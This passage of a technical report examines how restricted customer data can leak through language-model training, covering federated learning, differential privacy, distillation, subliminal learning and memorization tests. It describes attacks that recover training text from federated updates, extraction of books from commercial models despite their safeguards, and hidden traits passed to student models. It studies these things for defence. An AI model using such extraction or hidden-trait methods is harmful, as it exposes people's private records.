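| News expert alone | 32.5 | 2.5 | 0.0 | 77.7 |
| FlexOlmo | 52.4 | 48.5 | 17.2 | 80.7 |

The average rises by 24 per cent over the public model, a good result but smaller than the 41 per cent gain that Shi and colleagues advertise. A smaller experiment with four experts gives a better idea of how much separation lowers performance. FlexOlmo scored 47.8, while an ordinary mixture-of-experts model scored 51.5 after training on all the same data together with about twice the computing. When the ordinary model had the same computing budget as FlexOlmo and saw only half the data, it scored 46.3.

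An owner can later withdraw its data by removing its expert. When Shi and colleagues removed the news expert, the model got worse at writing news and barely changed on unrelated tasks. Removal takes the owner's data out completely because no other expert learned from it. In an optional last step, each owner picks public documents that resemble its private ones, and the developers use them to tune the whole router. If they do this, removing an expert afterwards would leave some trace of that owner's choices in the routing of the other experts.

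Switching off a module in Country B does not remove its file from the country. FlexOlmo lets owners keep their data at home, but they must share the expert's weights, which could count as an export under a content test. They also share a routing vector, which starts as the average embedding of a sample of their documents. *MetaMoE* (2026) proposes blending in public data so that a recipient cannot read the private average directly from the vector. The concern is greatest for small datasets, where one document can shift the average noticeably. Owners also train the vector further before sharing it, which should obscure the average somewhat.

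The weights themselves leak a little of the training data. Shi and colleagues prompted their models with the first 32 tokens of each of 10,000 maths documents and generated the next 256 tokens ten times per document. They counted a document as extracted if any attempt was at least 90 per cent similar to the original. They extracted 1.6 per cent of the documents from a model trained only on the maths data and 0.7 per cent from FlexOlmo with the maths expert. The rate was 0.1 per cent for the public model, which was not trained on the maths data, apparently because some openings have only one likely continuation.

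The researchers chose maths because it was the smallest dataset and the expert trained on it three times, so they expected other experts to leak less. They consider this level of leakage acceptable for some data owners but recommend differential privacy for sensitive data. If the payments company's records leaked at 0.7 per cent, 7,000 customers in Country A would be exposed. The real rate could be quite different because payment records are not maths documents, but a content test allows little leakage.

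The company could avoid the problem by keeping A's expert on servers in A, which is the adapter design with a bigger module. The extra size may not help. Pirchert and colleagues replaced FlexOlmo's full-size experts with adapters of various ranks, which raised the average on their benchmarks from 45.46 to 47.18 and cut the model from 33.27 billion weights to 10.75 billion. They picked the ranks partly by looking at results on the same benchmarks, which biases the comparison in the adapters' favor, but the smaller model does use less memory.

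### Loading only what a user may use

Some companies would prefer to keep all the modules on one system and choose among them for each user. Jayaraman, Marathe and colleagues built such a system in *Permissioned LLMs* (2025) for businesses whose employees have different access rights. The software uses a user's credentials to look up which data collections they may see, then answers with adapters trained only on those collections. An adapter that isn't loaded cannot influence the answer. This is a stronger guarantee than instructing the model to withhold restricted data, because users can often get a model to ignore its instructions.

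The difficulty comes when a user is allowed to see several collections. Jayaraman and colleagues tried running the adapters side by side, merging them into one, and training a new adapter on the combined data. They compared these methods by measuring how much accuracy on a collection's questions dropped when they loaded adapters for other collections instead. A large drop means the right adapters add something the others lack. For one model, with a user allowed to see two collections of general-knowledge questions, the drop was 0.59 with newly trained adapters, 0.20 with adapters side by side and 0.18 with merged ones.

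Training a new adapter for every combination of data collections quickly gets expensive, because ten collections can form 1,023 combinations. *SecureLLM* (2024) points out that training a separate model for each set of permissions would be secure, but the number of models would grow exponentially. A company sorting data by country would normally need far fewer combinations, since few users are entitled to data from an arbitrary mixture of countries.

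Jayaraman and colleagues also used membership inference, a statistical test of whether a given record was in the training data. They loaded one collection's adapter and checked whether the test could tell that collection's records from another's. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1.0 is perfect. Across four datasets and two models, average scores for single adapters ranged from 0.93 to 1.00, which they take as evidence that the access controls work.

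Sivaramakrishnan, Kombaiah Seetha and colleagues (2026), in *PermDoRA*, interpreted the same measure in the opposite way. They got scores of about 0.61 when they combined rank-16 adapters according to users' permissions, and about 0.65 with single adapters. Because these scores are above 0.5, they concluded that their system does not offer strong privacy and should not count as strict isolation. They also tried a more careful way of merging adapters, hoping to stop them from interfering with one another, but it did no better than a plain average.

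Both readings make some sense, but the second matters more for a border rule. If the software never loads a barred adapter, the separation doesn't depend on the score. But a high score means that anyone who obtains the adapter can tell whose records went into it. An auditor might welcome a score of 1.00 as proof that the right adapter was running, but should worry if that adapter is on a server abroad.

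More recent systems use one shared model instead of separate modules. *Activation-Space Anchored Access Control for Multi-Class Permission Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) describes steering the model's internal calculations according to the user's permissions, with no extra training. It argues that restricted knowledge and general ability are too entangled to separate without damaging the model. *Permit* (2026) also intervenes inside a shared model. These methods might help a company pass an access test, but the restricted data stays in the shared weights, so they don't help it pass a content test if it copies the model file abroad.

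Even with separate adapters, a permission system only controls what users receive. If the payments company kept A's adapter on a central server in Country B, the adapter would have left A and an administrator in B could load it, even if customers in B never got an answer from it. Jayaraman and colleagues assume that users cannot tamper with their credentials. For a border rule, those credentials would also have to record where a user is or, under a rule like the American one, who controls the user's employer.

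### Federated learning

In federated learning, several sites train one shared model without pooling their records. Suppose the payments company puts a coordinating server in Country B and keeps the batches of 1,000 records from before, with 200 from A and 800 from B. A basic round works like this:

1. The server sends the current weights, θ, to both countries.
2. Each country computes the average gradient on its own records. Call these G_A and G_B.
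3. Each country sends its gradient to the server and keeps its records.
4. The server combines the two in proportion to the number of records, updates the weights and sends them out again.

The update is

θ_new = θ − η · (0.2·G_A + 0.8·G_B)

where η again sets the size of the step. This is exactly the update that the company would have made by putting all 1,000 records on one computer. Federated learning changes where the calculation happens, but in this basic form the shared model learns the same things from Country A's customers as it would have from pooled data. In practice, sites often take several steps before reporting back, and the result then differs somewhat from pooled training.

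It is also slow, because the sites have to synchronize and the updates are as large as the model. With 7 billion weights at two bytes each, Country A would send 14 gigabytes a round, or 70 terabytes over 5,000 rounds. Shi and colleagues cite this overhead, along with weaker performance, as a reason few developers train language models this way.

### What an update gives away

A gradient can reveal the text it was computed from. In many models, each token has its own row of input weights, and that row gets a non-zero gradient only if the token appeared in the batch. The gradient therefore contains something close to a list of the words used. An attacker who also has the model's weights can go further with gradient inversion, which involves guessing a sentence, computing the gradient it would produce and checking whether that matches the real one.

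The server is the obvious attacker because it sees each site's update. Secure aggregation is meant to hide those updates from it. In a common version, pairs of sites agree on secret random numbers that cancel out in the total. If site A's update is 3, site B's is 5 and their secret number is 100, A sends 103 and B sends −95. The server learns only that the total is 8. According to *DisAgg* (2026), combining secure aggregation with differential privacy provably guarantees that nobody can reconstruct an individual user's data from the messages.

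On its own, though, secure aggregation doesn't help the payments company. Country B can subtract its own update, 5, from the total, 8, and recover A's update exactly. Dividing Country A's records among ten servers in A would not help, because B could still work out their combined update. The company would need other participants that B doesn't control, and even then the total might reveal too much.

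In *Stealing Exact Training Data from Other Clients during Federated Learning*, Shrikanth, Dambalkar and colleagues (2026) showed that an ordinary participant can recover text from other sites' training data. The attacker followed the rules and saw only the shared weights before and after a round. It used them to calculate the combined update, then subtracted its own contribution. Next, it identified the tokens in the other sites' data, assembled likely sentences and checked each one against the remaining update. Whenever a sentence fitted, the attacker subtracted that sentence's gradient, which made the rest easier to find.

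In one test, four other sites had each trained on 32 short film-review excerpts. The attacker recovered 100 of the 128 excerpts word for word and produced no false ones. It found 51 on the first pass, then subtracted those and tried again to find the other 49. The recovery rate fell as the sites contributed more text, to about 40 per cent with 512 sentences, and approached zero for very large totals.

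The full attack works only on models with a particular internal layout, including the Pythia and GPT-J families, and a reduced version is less precise on others. It might also do worse on account numbers than on ordinary prose. When the researchers stopped the attack from using a language model to favor natural-sounding text, it recovered 48 sentences instead of 100, and account numbers don't resemble natural text. But the payments company's batches are too small to rely on for protection. If a record takes 50 tokens, A's 200 records contain 10,000. That is about 2.4 times the width of a model that represents each token with 4,096 numbers, and the attack recovered exact sentences from batches with up to four times as many tokens as the model's width.

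Capping the size of the gradients, a common precaution, made no difference. Adding random noise to them reduced exact recovery to zero at every noise level the researchers tried. Server-side attacks on combined updates are also improving. *SOMP* (Li and Li, 2026) also reconstructs text from gradients that mix several samples, although Shrikanth and colleagues recovered no exact sentences with that method in their tests.

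### Where the shared model stands legally

Even if nobody intercepts an update, the finished model has learned from every site. In a preliminary test for *Simple Yet Effective* (2025), researchers gave models the beginnings of training texts and compared their continuations with the originals. After ten rounds, federated models reproduced less of the texts than a model trained on pooled data, but clearly more than one that had never seen them. *Exploring Cross-Client Memorization of Training Data in Large Language Models* (2025) also found memorization across sites in a federated model, though less than within a single site.

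Hogan Lovells' *AI and federated learning*, a law firm's note on drug development, lists reduced exposure to data transfer rules among the advantages of federated learning, since only combined updates cross borders. It also acknowledges that locally trained models may contain leftover personal data. Regulators are more cautious. *TechDispatch on Federated Learning*, a June 2025 joint report by Spain's data protection agency (AEPD) and the European Data Protection Supervisor, advises against assuming that either the updates or the resulting model is anonymous, and calls for a technical and legal analysis of each case. The UK government's *Data protection considerations for implementing federated learning* (Responsible Technology Adoption Unit, 2024) recommends assessing whether an attacker could observe a single site's update and, if there is a risk of exposing identifiable data, adding other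 privacy techniques.

Under a content test, the payments company still has to determine whether its updates contain restricted data when they leave Country A, and whether the finished model contains any when it runs in Country B. Under an access test, it has to determine whether people in Country B can get restricted data from either one, because staff who run the server there can inspect the updates and customers there can query the model.

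The result of the origin test depends almost entirely on how the regulator classifies the updates. The company built its model lawfully if the regulator treats them as just numbers, because then no restricted data moved. But if they count as restricted data, the company made an unlawful export in each of 5,000 rounds, and the regulator could order it to destroy the whole shared model.

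## Limiting what a shared model learns from restricted records

The payments company may still want one model that learns from all 5,000,000 records, for example to catch a type of fraud that shows up only in the combined data. It could train that model in Country A and copy the weights to Country B, but the weights might contain customer records from A. The company therefore wants the model to learn what customers have in common and as little as possible about any one of them.

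### Masking identifiers before training

Before training, the company could run software that replaces names, phone numbers and account numbers with placeholders. But if the software missed the account number in 1 per cent of Country A's records, 10,000 customers' numbers would go into the training data. The company could estimate the miss rate by checking a sample by hand, but the sample would have to be large. Finding no misses among 3,000 account numbers would show, with 95 per cent confidence, only that the rate is below about 0.1 per cent, which could still leave almost 1,000 customers' numbers in the data.

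A low miss rate can also mislead, because it covers only the kinds of identifier that the software looks for. Zhao, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring The Empirical Privacy Landscape of Synthetic Data*, generated 5,000 artificial patient records and added 100 fake patients, each taking a drug with an invented name. If a trained model gave one of those names a high probability, it had probably memorized the name from these records. OpenAI's Privacy Filter removed details such as patients' names and addresses but left the drug names, which are not identifiers. Models trained on the filtered records generally leaked the drug names about as much as models trained on the originals. The experiment measured what the trained models leaked, not the filter's miss rate. Filtering payment records has the same weakness, since regular payments to a small clinic could identify a customer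 even with her name removed.

Zhao and colleagues had a language model rewrite each record, replacing any unusual detail with a plausible fictional one. This leaked less than masking and generally left the trained model more useful than differential privacy did, but it comes with no mathematical guarantee. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 protected the records better as a rewriter than the small open-weight model Qwen3.5-4B. If GPT-5.5 runs on servers outside Country A, the payments company would have to export every record to protect it. The company could instead run the open model in Country A and accept weaker protection.

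### How differential privacy works

Differential privacy limits the training process and leaves the records as they are. It compares two training runs, one with a particular record and one without it. A training method M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every two datasets D and D′ that differ by one record, and every set S of possible outcomes,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

The outcome can be anything someone does with the finished model, such as getting it to produce a customer's account number. A smaller ε (epsilon) means a stricter limit. δ (delta) is an extra allowance that should be far below one divided by the number of records.

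With ε = 2, one record can multiply the probability of an outcome by at most e², or about 7.4, plus δ. Suppose an attacker has a one-in-a-billion chance of getting a customer's account number from a model trained without her record. If the company adds her record to the training data, the chance rises to at most 7.4 in a billion, plus δ. This limit holds for any attack, including future ones, and for attackers who have the model's weights.

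The usual method is called DP-SGD. It changes the ordinary training step as follows:

1. The program draws a random batch, giving every record the same small chance of being in it.
2. It computes a separate gradient for each record in the batch.
3. It clips each gradient, which means shrinking any gradient longer than a fixed length C down to that length. If C is 1, the gradient (3, 4), whose length is 5, becomes (0.6, 0.8).
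4. It adds up the clipped gradients, adds random noise to every number in the total, divides by the batch size and updates the weights.
5. It keeps a running total of the privacy cost, and training stops before the total exceeds the chosen ε and δ.

In symbols, the update is

θ_new = θ − η · (1/B) · (Σ clip(∇ℓ(xᵢ; θ), C) + z)

where z is noise drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation σC, and σ is the noise multiplier. Clipping caps what one record can contribute, and the noise hides whether the contribution was there at all. Both are necessary. In the attack on federated learning described earlier, clipping alone did not stop the attacker from recovering text, while noise did.

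For a given σ, the program adds the same amount of noise to the total whatever the batch size, so the noise has less effect in larger batches. Google's VaultGemma, the best-known model trained this way, used batches of about 518,000 text sequences, or about one in 25,000 of the sequences in its 13-trillion-token dataset. A batch of that size would include a tenth of the payments company's records at every step. Each record would affect a much larger share of the updates than each sequence did in VaultGemma's training, so the company would need more noise to reach the same ε over the same number of steps.

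### What private training costs

Google released VaultGemma in September 2025. It has 1 billion weights, and Google trained it with differential privacy from the start. The technical report, *VaultGemma* (2025), gives a guarantee of ε ≤ 2 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ for each sequence of 1,024 tokens. It compares the model with Gemma 3, a similar-sized Google model trained without differential privacy, and with OpenAI's GPT-2 from 2019:

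| Benchmark | VaultGemma | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy science questions (ARC-E) | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |
| Choosing a sensible ending (HellaSwag) | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |
| Social situations (SIQA) | 46.2 | 49.3 | not reported |
| Trivia (TriviaQA) | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |

The largest gap is in trivia, which makes sense because trivia questions often depend on facts that appear in few documents. In return, VaultGemma showed no memorization in Google's test. Google gave it the first 50 tokens of about a million training samples, and it never produced the next 50, even with small differences. Every ordinary Gemma model reproduced some of its training data.

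VaultGemma seems to have no larger successor. In September 2026, *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues, 2026) still used it as the example of a privately pretrained model. Developers have applied differential privacy to bigger models, but only in later stages of training. For example, *Private Direct Preference Optimization for LLM Alignment* (2026) applied it to models of up to 32 billion weights at ε = 0.5. That guarantee covers people's judgements about which answers they prefer, but not the text the models had already learned from.

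This gap matters less to the payments company. It could start with a model trained only on public text, then use differential privacy when fine-tuning it (training it further) on customer records. Ramesh and colleagues found that private fine-tuning did not significantly damage what a model had already learned.

Differential privacy made new facts harder to learn. Ramesh and colleagues fine-tuned a 6-billion-weight model on about 20,000 Wikipedia articles, including some on AI products that didn't exist when the model was first trained. They then had it write articles about those products and checked the claims. The original model, without fine-tuning, got 32.9 per cent of its claims right. After fine-tuning, the figure was 37.7 per cent without differential privacy, 33.8 per cent at ε = 16 and 31.6 per cent at ε = 8. At ε = 8, the model had apparently learned almost none of the new facts,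 and it made up wrong answers instead of leaving gaps.

They also trained the much smaller GPT-2 on invented facts, such as the capitals of fictional places. Without noise, the model learned facts that appeared once in each pass through the data. At ε = 30, a fact had to appear 60 times per pass for the model to learn it, and at ε = 13 or below the model learned none of them even at 60. These thresholds probably won't carry over to a larger model and millions of records. Still, the payments company should expect private training to keep the model from learning a rare refund rule as well as an account number. The company could put such rules in the documents that the assistant searches.

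### From one record to a whole country

The guarantee weakens quickly when a person has more than one record. If removing one record can change a probability by a factor of 7.4, removing ten can change it by a factor of 7.4¹⁰. In general, the ε for a group of records is the ε for one record multiplied by the number of records.

| Records that differ | ε | Largest change in a probability, ignoring δ |
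|---|---|---|
| One record | 2 | 7.4 times |
| One customer's 10 records | 20 | 485 million times |
| Country A's 1,000,000 records | 2,000,000 | A factor with 868,589 digits |

For a customer with ten records, the attacker's one-in-a-billion chance could rise to almost one in two. VaultGemma's δ also grows, from about one in nine billion for one record to nearly one in 100 for ten. At 13 records it exceeds 1, and since no probability can be higher than 1, the guarantee no longer limits the attacker's chance.

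These are worst cases, and actual leakage can be far lower. Zhao and colleagues included some of their fake patients in the training data 64 times and trained with DP-SGD at ε = 8 per record. The group calculation gives ε = 512 for those patients, which guarantees no meaningful protection, but the model still leaked little about them. The payments company could use such a result as supporting evidence, but it couldn't claim a mathematical guarantee for customers with many records.

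A better solution is to treat all of a customer's records as one unit and clip their combined gradient. *VaultGemma*, Google's announcement of the model (Sinha and McKenna, 2025), recommends this kind of user-level protection when it is clear which data belongs to which user. Payment data mostly meets that condition, although a transfer between two customers concerns both and may appear in both histories.

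The same solution doesn't work for a country. If the company set ε = 2 for all of Country A's records together, the finished model would have to behave much as if it had never been trained on them, so there would be little reason to include them.

Protection for individuals still limits how many customers the model exposes. Suppose each customer has one record, nobody else's record contains her account number, and an attacker gets one guess per customer. With ε = 2, each guess has at most about a 7.4 in a billion chance of being correct. Across all 1,000,000 customers in A, the expected number of correct guesses is therefore below 0.01.

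But the method doesn't keep a country's aggregate patterns out of the weights. Sinha and McKenna explain that VaultGemma responds essentially as if it had never been trained on a fact that appeared in only one training sequence, but can generally provide a fact that appeared in many. If a ministry in Country A pays 50,000 of the company's customers on the same day each month, the shared model could learn the ministry's payroll schedule without memorizing anyone's salary.

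Whether that matters depends on what the law protects. Under a content test for personal data, a payroll schedule usually wouldn't count because it isn't about a particular person. A law that restricts government or security-related data might forbid exporting this kind of pattern. Privacy techniques would also help the company less under an access test modelled on the US rule, since that rule covers bulk data even after anonymisation. Under an origin test, differential privacy doesn't help if the company moved the records unlawfully.

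### Synthetic data and smaller models

Anything made from a model with a differential privacy guarantee has the same guarantee, as long as making it doesn't involve going back to the original records. This property is called post-processing. In the notation of *Protecting User Prompts Via Character-Level Differential Privacy* (2026), if M is ε-differentially private, then so is M′ ∘ M, where M′ is any procedure run on M's output.

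The company could therefore fine-tune a model privately in Country A, use it to generate a million artificial customer histories and send those to Country B. A team there could train any model on them without weakening the guarantee. *Advancing the State-of-the-Art in Empirical Privacy Auditing* (2026) describes this as a useful way to produce realistic text without exposing the sensitive originals. The company must not use real records as prompts, because that would draw on the private data again. If it privately trains a second model on the same records, also at ε = 2, the two models together have ε = 4.

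Synthetic data made without differential privacy can reveal who was in the original data. In *The Canary's Echo*, Meeus, Wutschitz and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a model on film reviews or news articles and had it generate new ones. An attacker who saw only the generated text had a membership inference score of 0.71 for the reviews and 0.66 for the news, both better than guessing. Planted records were harder to detect from the text than from the model itself, and had to appear eight times as often in the training data to be equally detectable.

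Distillation means training a "student" model to imitate a "teacher", as the payments company's engineer did with the assistant's logs. Borkar, Chadha and colleagues (2026), in *Memorization Dynamics in Knowledge Distillation for Language Models*, found that distillation passes on little memorized text. A 12-billion-weight teacher reproduced 0.33 per cent of its training examples, an ordinary 1.4-billion-weight model 0.17 per cent, and a student of the same size as the ordinary model 0.07 per cent. Of the 1,955 examples that the teacher had memorized and the ordinary model had not, the student memorized 18.

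That student also trained on the original examples, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when a student sees only the teacher's output. Behrens and Zdeborová (2025), in *Dataset Distillation for Memorized Data*, tested this more directly in small networks, using students that learned from the probabilities the teacher gave to each possible answer. The students could reproduce at least part of the data that the teacher had memorized and they had never seen, and in some cases all of it. In some tests the data was random, so the students could not have worked it out from a general pattern. It is unclear how much this happens in large language models, but the company would be wise not to send the teacher's full probabilities across the border.

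### Subliminal learning

Student models can also pick up traits that people can't see in the training text. In *Subliminal Learning* (Cloud, Le and colleagues, 2025), a teacher model with a preference for owls generated sequences of numbers. A student trained on those numbers developed the same preference, though the data never mentioned owls. The effect generally appeared only when teacher and student came from the same base model. According to Nature Asia, the researchers acknowledged that such preferences are simple and that they don't know how the transfer works.

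More complex knowledge can also transfer from teacher to student. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) trained a teacher model to predict the outputs of a small, randomly generated neural network. They then trained a student on unrelated text from the teacher, after filtering out all digits and task-related words. The student explained 38 per cent of the variation in the network's outputs, compared with 92 per cent for the teacher and 27 per cent for a simple linear formula. This worked only when the student learned from the teacher's probabilities. Students trained on the words alone learned the right answer format, but their answers were no better than always guessing the average.

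In another test, the teacher answered in French whenever a prompt contained a woman's name. Students trained on its number sequences alone answered in French for 23.5 per cent of such prompts, and never for prompts with men's names. This required a training set 50 times larger, and the effect was still weaker.

Researchers disagree about how robust subliminal learning is. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found that it disappeared when they trained all of a model's weights instead of a low-rank adapter. It also usually faded when they changed the student's standing instructions. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, produced it while training all the weights, so it can't be purely a side effect of adapters.

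Tang and colleagues also found some transfer between different models, though much less than between copies of the same one. With identical models, the student ended up with a stronger preference than any comparison student in 97 per cent of runs, and the preference typically rose by 35 percentage points. Between two model families, Pythia and OLMo, this happened in 14 per cent of runs, with a typical rise of 2.5 points. These models were small, and *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) found no transfer in either direction between larger OLMo and Qwen models.

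These experiments show that the payments company can't rule out that A's data influenced a student by searching the student's training text for forbidden words. Rewording the text may not help either, since *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) cites evidence that hidden traits can survive faithful paraphrasing. No student in these experiments learned a person's record, so they don't show that a student could learn an account number in the same way.

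The risk is greatest when all countries share one base model and Country A adds a local adapter. If a team in B trains its copy of the base on answers from A's assistant, teacher and student have the same base model, and subliminal learning is strongest in that case. Starting from an unrelated base should weaken the effect. If the company trained A's adapter with differential privacy, the guarantee also covers anything derived from the adapter's answers. That limits what hidden signals can carry about any one customer, but patterns common to many of A's customers could still get through.

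## Testing whether a trained model reveals restricted data

Suppose the payments company trains its shared model in Country A on all 5,000,000 records and then wants to copy the weights to Country B. Masking or differential privacy may have limited what the model learned about individual customers, but the company still has to measure how much the model can reveal about them. The simplest test is to give the model the first half of a customer's record and check whether it produces the second half. The result can mislead because payment records are repetitive, so the model may correctly complete one it never saw. The model may also fail to complete a record that a more persistent attacker could recover.

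### Why a correct completion is weak evidence

*Extractable Memorization from First Principles* (Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) starts with a deliberately flawed test, which shows a model a passage and asks it to repeat it. A capable model usually will. OLMo 2 32B Instruct, an open model from Ai2, repeated passages from its training data and passages from elsewhere at the same rate, so its success is not evidence that it memorized them.

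More serious methods can have the same flaw. One searches for a prompt that makes a model produce a chosen sentence, and counts the sentence as extracted if the prompt is shorter than the sentence. It works on Llama 2 13B for a famous quotation from the hockey player Wayne Gretzky. But Cooper and colleagues also got it to work for something the basketball player Jalen Brunson said in 2026, long after that model's training ended. Llama 2 may well have memorized the Gretzky quotation, but this method can't show that it did.

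Testing for memorization requires comparing the probability a model gives the text with the probability it gives similar text that it cannot have memorized. The probability of a continuation is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. If a model gives each correct token a probability of 0.9, a 10-token continuation has a probability of about 0.35 and a 50-token continuation about 0.005. A model can therefore often reproduce a short sequence without having memorized it. This makes memorized personal data harder to detect, because names and phone numbers are short and much of a payment record is standard wording.

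### Comparing with records the model never saw

Cooper and colleagues propose a conformal test, which uses unseen sequences as controls. The payments company could run it like this:

1. Collect 999 records in Country A from after the training cutoff, matched to the training records in format, length and type of payment.
2. Give the model the start of each control and calculate the probability it assigns to the rest. This is the control's score.
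3. Set the false-positive rate, α, at 1 per cent before looking at any scores.
4. Score a training record in the same way and claim memorization only if it beats the cutoff.

For a training record s and N controls, the p-value is

p(s) = (1 + number of controls scoring at least as high as s) / (N + 1)

and the company claims memorization if p(s) ≤ α. This is the same as using the K-th highest control score as the cutoff, where

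K = ⌊α(N + 1)⌋ = ⌊0.01 × 1,000⌋ = 10

The record has to score strictly higher than the tenth-highest control. At most nine controls can then match or exceed the record's score, which keeps p at or below 10/1,000.

If the record were unseen like the 999 controls, it would be equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in a ranking with them, so it would reach the top ten 1 per cent of the time. The smallest possible p-value with 999 controls is 0.001, so a company that wants a false-positive rate below 0.1 per cent needs more controls.

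Cooper and colleagues tried this on the base version of OLMo 2 32B with 5,000 Wikipedia passages from its training data and 5,000 from entries dated after its training cutoff. Each prompt was 50 tokens long.

| Measure | 10-token continuations | 50-token continuations |
|---|---|---|
| Training passages reproduced exactly | 7.54% | 0.74% |
| False-positive rate of that exact-match test | 1.84% | 0.04% |
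| Cutoff probability at a 0.1% false-positive rate | 0.95 | 0.0000089 |
| Memorization rate at that cutoff, after subtracting false positives | 1.06% | 2.64% |

In the first two rows, the model always chose the most likely next token. At 10 tokens, about a quarter of the apparent extractions would be expected even without memorization. Exact copies of 50 tokens were one-tenth as common but were much better evidence of memorization. With a separate cutoff for each length, the longer sequences reveal more memorization than the shorter ones.

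Controls that contain text the model could have memorized raise the threshold for detecting memorization, so the test misses some of it. Twelve of the 5,000 Wikipedia controls turned out to contain text from before the training cutoff. At the strictest setting for 50-token continuations, removing them raised the measured memorization rate from 0.44 to 3.06 per cent. Cooper and colleagues call this error conservative, since researchers in the field would rather miss some memorization than claim too much. That makes sense for an expert witness in a copyright case, but a regulator deciding whether a model may leave the country should worry more about missed memorization.

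Payment data is especially prone to this problem. A customer in the training data may pay the same landlord again next month, and the new record will repeat an account number the model has already seen. The company could instead choose 999 customers at random before training and exclude all their records, including the other party's record of any transfer. These customers would be better controls than new customers, who may differ from established ones, because they would differ from the remaining customers only by chance.

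### Testing thousands of records at once

The 1 per cent false-positive rate applies to each record separately. If the company tests 100,000 training records and the model has memorized none of them, about 1,000 will still beat the cutoff. Those 1,000 records were in the training data, but the company would be mistaking ordinary good guesses for memorization.

The figure of 1,000 is itself uncertain because every test uses the same cutoff, and another set of 999 controls would have produced a different one. Under the distribution that Cooper and colleagues derive, 95 per cent of possible control sets would give a true false-positive rate between about 0.5 and 1.7 per cent, or roughly 500 to 1,700 false claims. If 1,400 records beat the cutoff, the best estimate is that the model memorized about 400 of them, but it could plausibly have memorized none. The test also doesn't identify which records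 the model memorized.

The company could correct for the number of tests. Keeping the chance of even one false claim at 5 per cent would take almost two million controls, twice the number of customer records it has from Country A. A less strict correction, the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, limits the expected share of false claims among the claims made. It sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest r for which the r-th p-value is at most r × 0.05 / 100,000, and accepts the first r claims. With 999 controls, the company would need at least 2,000 records with very high scores before it could accept any claim, while 9,999 controls would reduce that to 200. The procedure also needs scores without ties, or ties broken at random.

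The company can estimate how many records the model memorized without a reliable list of names, but it needs that list if it has to warn customers or retrain the model without their data.

### Memorized text that nobody could extract

A model can memorize text that it would practically never produce. To detect such memorization, Cooper and colleagues compared books in Llama 3.1 70B's training data with later books by the same authors. For *The Hunger Games*, the control was *Sunrise on the Reaping* with its quotations from Edgar Allan Poe removed. They counted a passage as memorized if it was more predictable to the model than every remaining passage in the control. They could not give a false-positive rate, because they examined whole documents rather than samples from a population.

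The cutoffs were between 10⁻²⁷ and 10⁻²¹. By this measure, the model had memorized 68.5 per cent of *The Da Vinci Code* and 53.3 per cent of *The Hunger Games*, but almost nothing of *Killer Instinct*, a fourth book in the test.

To see whether anyone could get such text out, one can calculate how many attempts it would take. Luo, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models*, give the usual formula:

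n ≥ log(1 − p) / log(1 − q)

where q is the probability of success in one attempt and p is the probability of at least one success in n attempts. If q is one in 1,000, a 95 per cent chance of success takes about 3,000 attempts. If q is 10⁻²¹, it takes about 3 × 10²¹, which at 1,000 attempts a second is nearly seven times the age of the universe. Within 100,000 attempts, someone could recover 12.3 per cent of *The Da Vinci Code* word for word. Cooper and colleagues therefore want to reserve the term "extractable memorization" for text that both beats the matched cutoff and comes out within a realistic number of attempts.

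A probability of 10⁻²¹ that a model will produce a record under random sampling is a poor guide to what someone with the model file could extract. It therefore may not satisfy a content test like the EDPB's, under which the likelihood of extraction must be "insignificant". Someone who has the weights doesn't need to wait for the model to produce the record by chance. An attacker who knows eight digits of a ten-digit account number can score all 100 possible endings and pick the most likely. Cooper and colleagues also mention a search method that has recovered some low-probability sequences in about 20 attempts.

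Books provide the most dramatic examples of extraction. *Extracting Books from Production Language Models* followed earlier work on open models, *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025), which reconstructed a highly memorized book from a single opening passage. Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, then tested four commercial systems in August and September 2025, all of which had safeguards. In one run per system, they recovered the following shares of the first Harry Potter book nearly word for word:

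| System | Share of the book recovered |
|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% |

The settings differed, so the table doesn't rank the systems by risk. Most experiments with other books recovered 10 per cent or less. A bestseller is also a poor stand-in for a customer record, because copies and quotations of it are all over the web, while a customer's payment history may appear in the training data once.

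### Names, addresses and phone numbers

*Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models* (Szep, Marin Ruiz and colleagues, 2026) studied records more like the payments company's. The researchers fine-tuned small models on synthetic financial documents and on two sets of German hospital records. The models learned tasks such as writing follow-up plans, for which patients' names were irrelevant. The researchers then gave each model the 50 tokens before a name and checked whether it produced the name.

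Llama 3.2 1B produced 3,601 names correctly after fine-tuning on the financial documents, compared with 3,402 before. On the pathology reports, with 32 attempts per prompt, the fine-tuned model produced 63 correct names and the original model produced 72. A company that tested only its finished model would have reported 63 leaks, although the test gave no sign that fine-tuning had added any.

On the hospital discharge summaries, the fine-tuned model did produce correct names more often than the original when the researchers made the test easier by supplying the text before a name plus its first letter. The original model produced 25 correct names and the fine-tuned model 91, though each set contained only 15 different names. This repetition makes it hard to say how many patients the leak affected. The payments company would have the same problem in its reporting, because 91 correct outputs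 could concern 91 customers or just a few whose details appear repeatedly.

Szep and colleagues found that how often a name appeared in the discharge summaries explained less than a quarter of the variation in how often the model produced it. Names in document headers, for example, appeared very often, but the model rarely produced them. Testing the company's most active customers may therefore miss the worst cases.

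Leakage also differed by language. In the financial documents, which covered seven languages, English and Spanish names leaked significantly more often than German, Italian and Swedish ones, typically by 2 to 4 percentage points. These documents were synthetic, so the ranking may not apply to real records. An average across languages could still hide a higher leakage rate in Country A's language.

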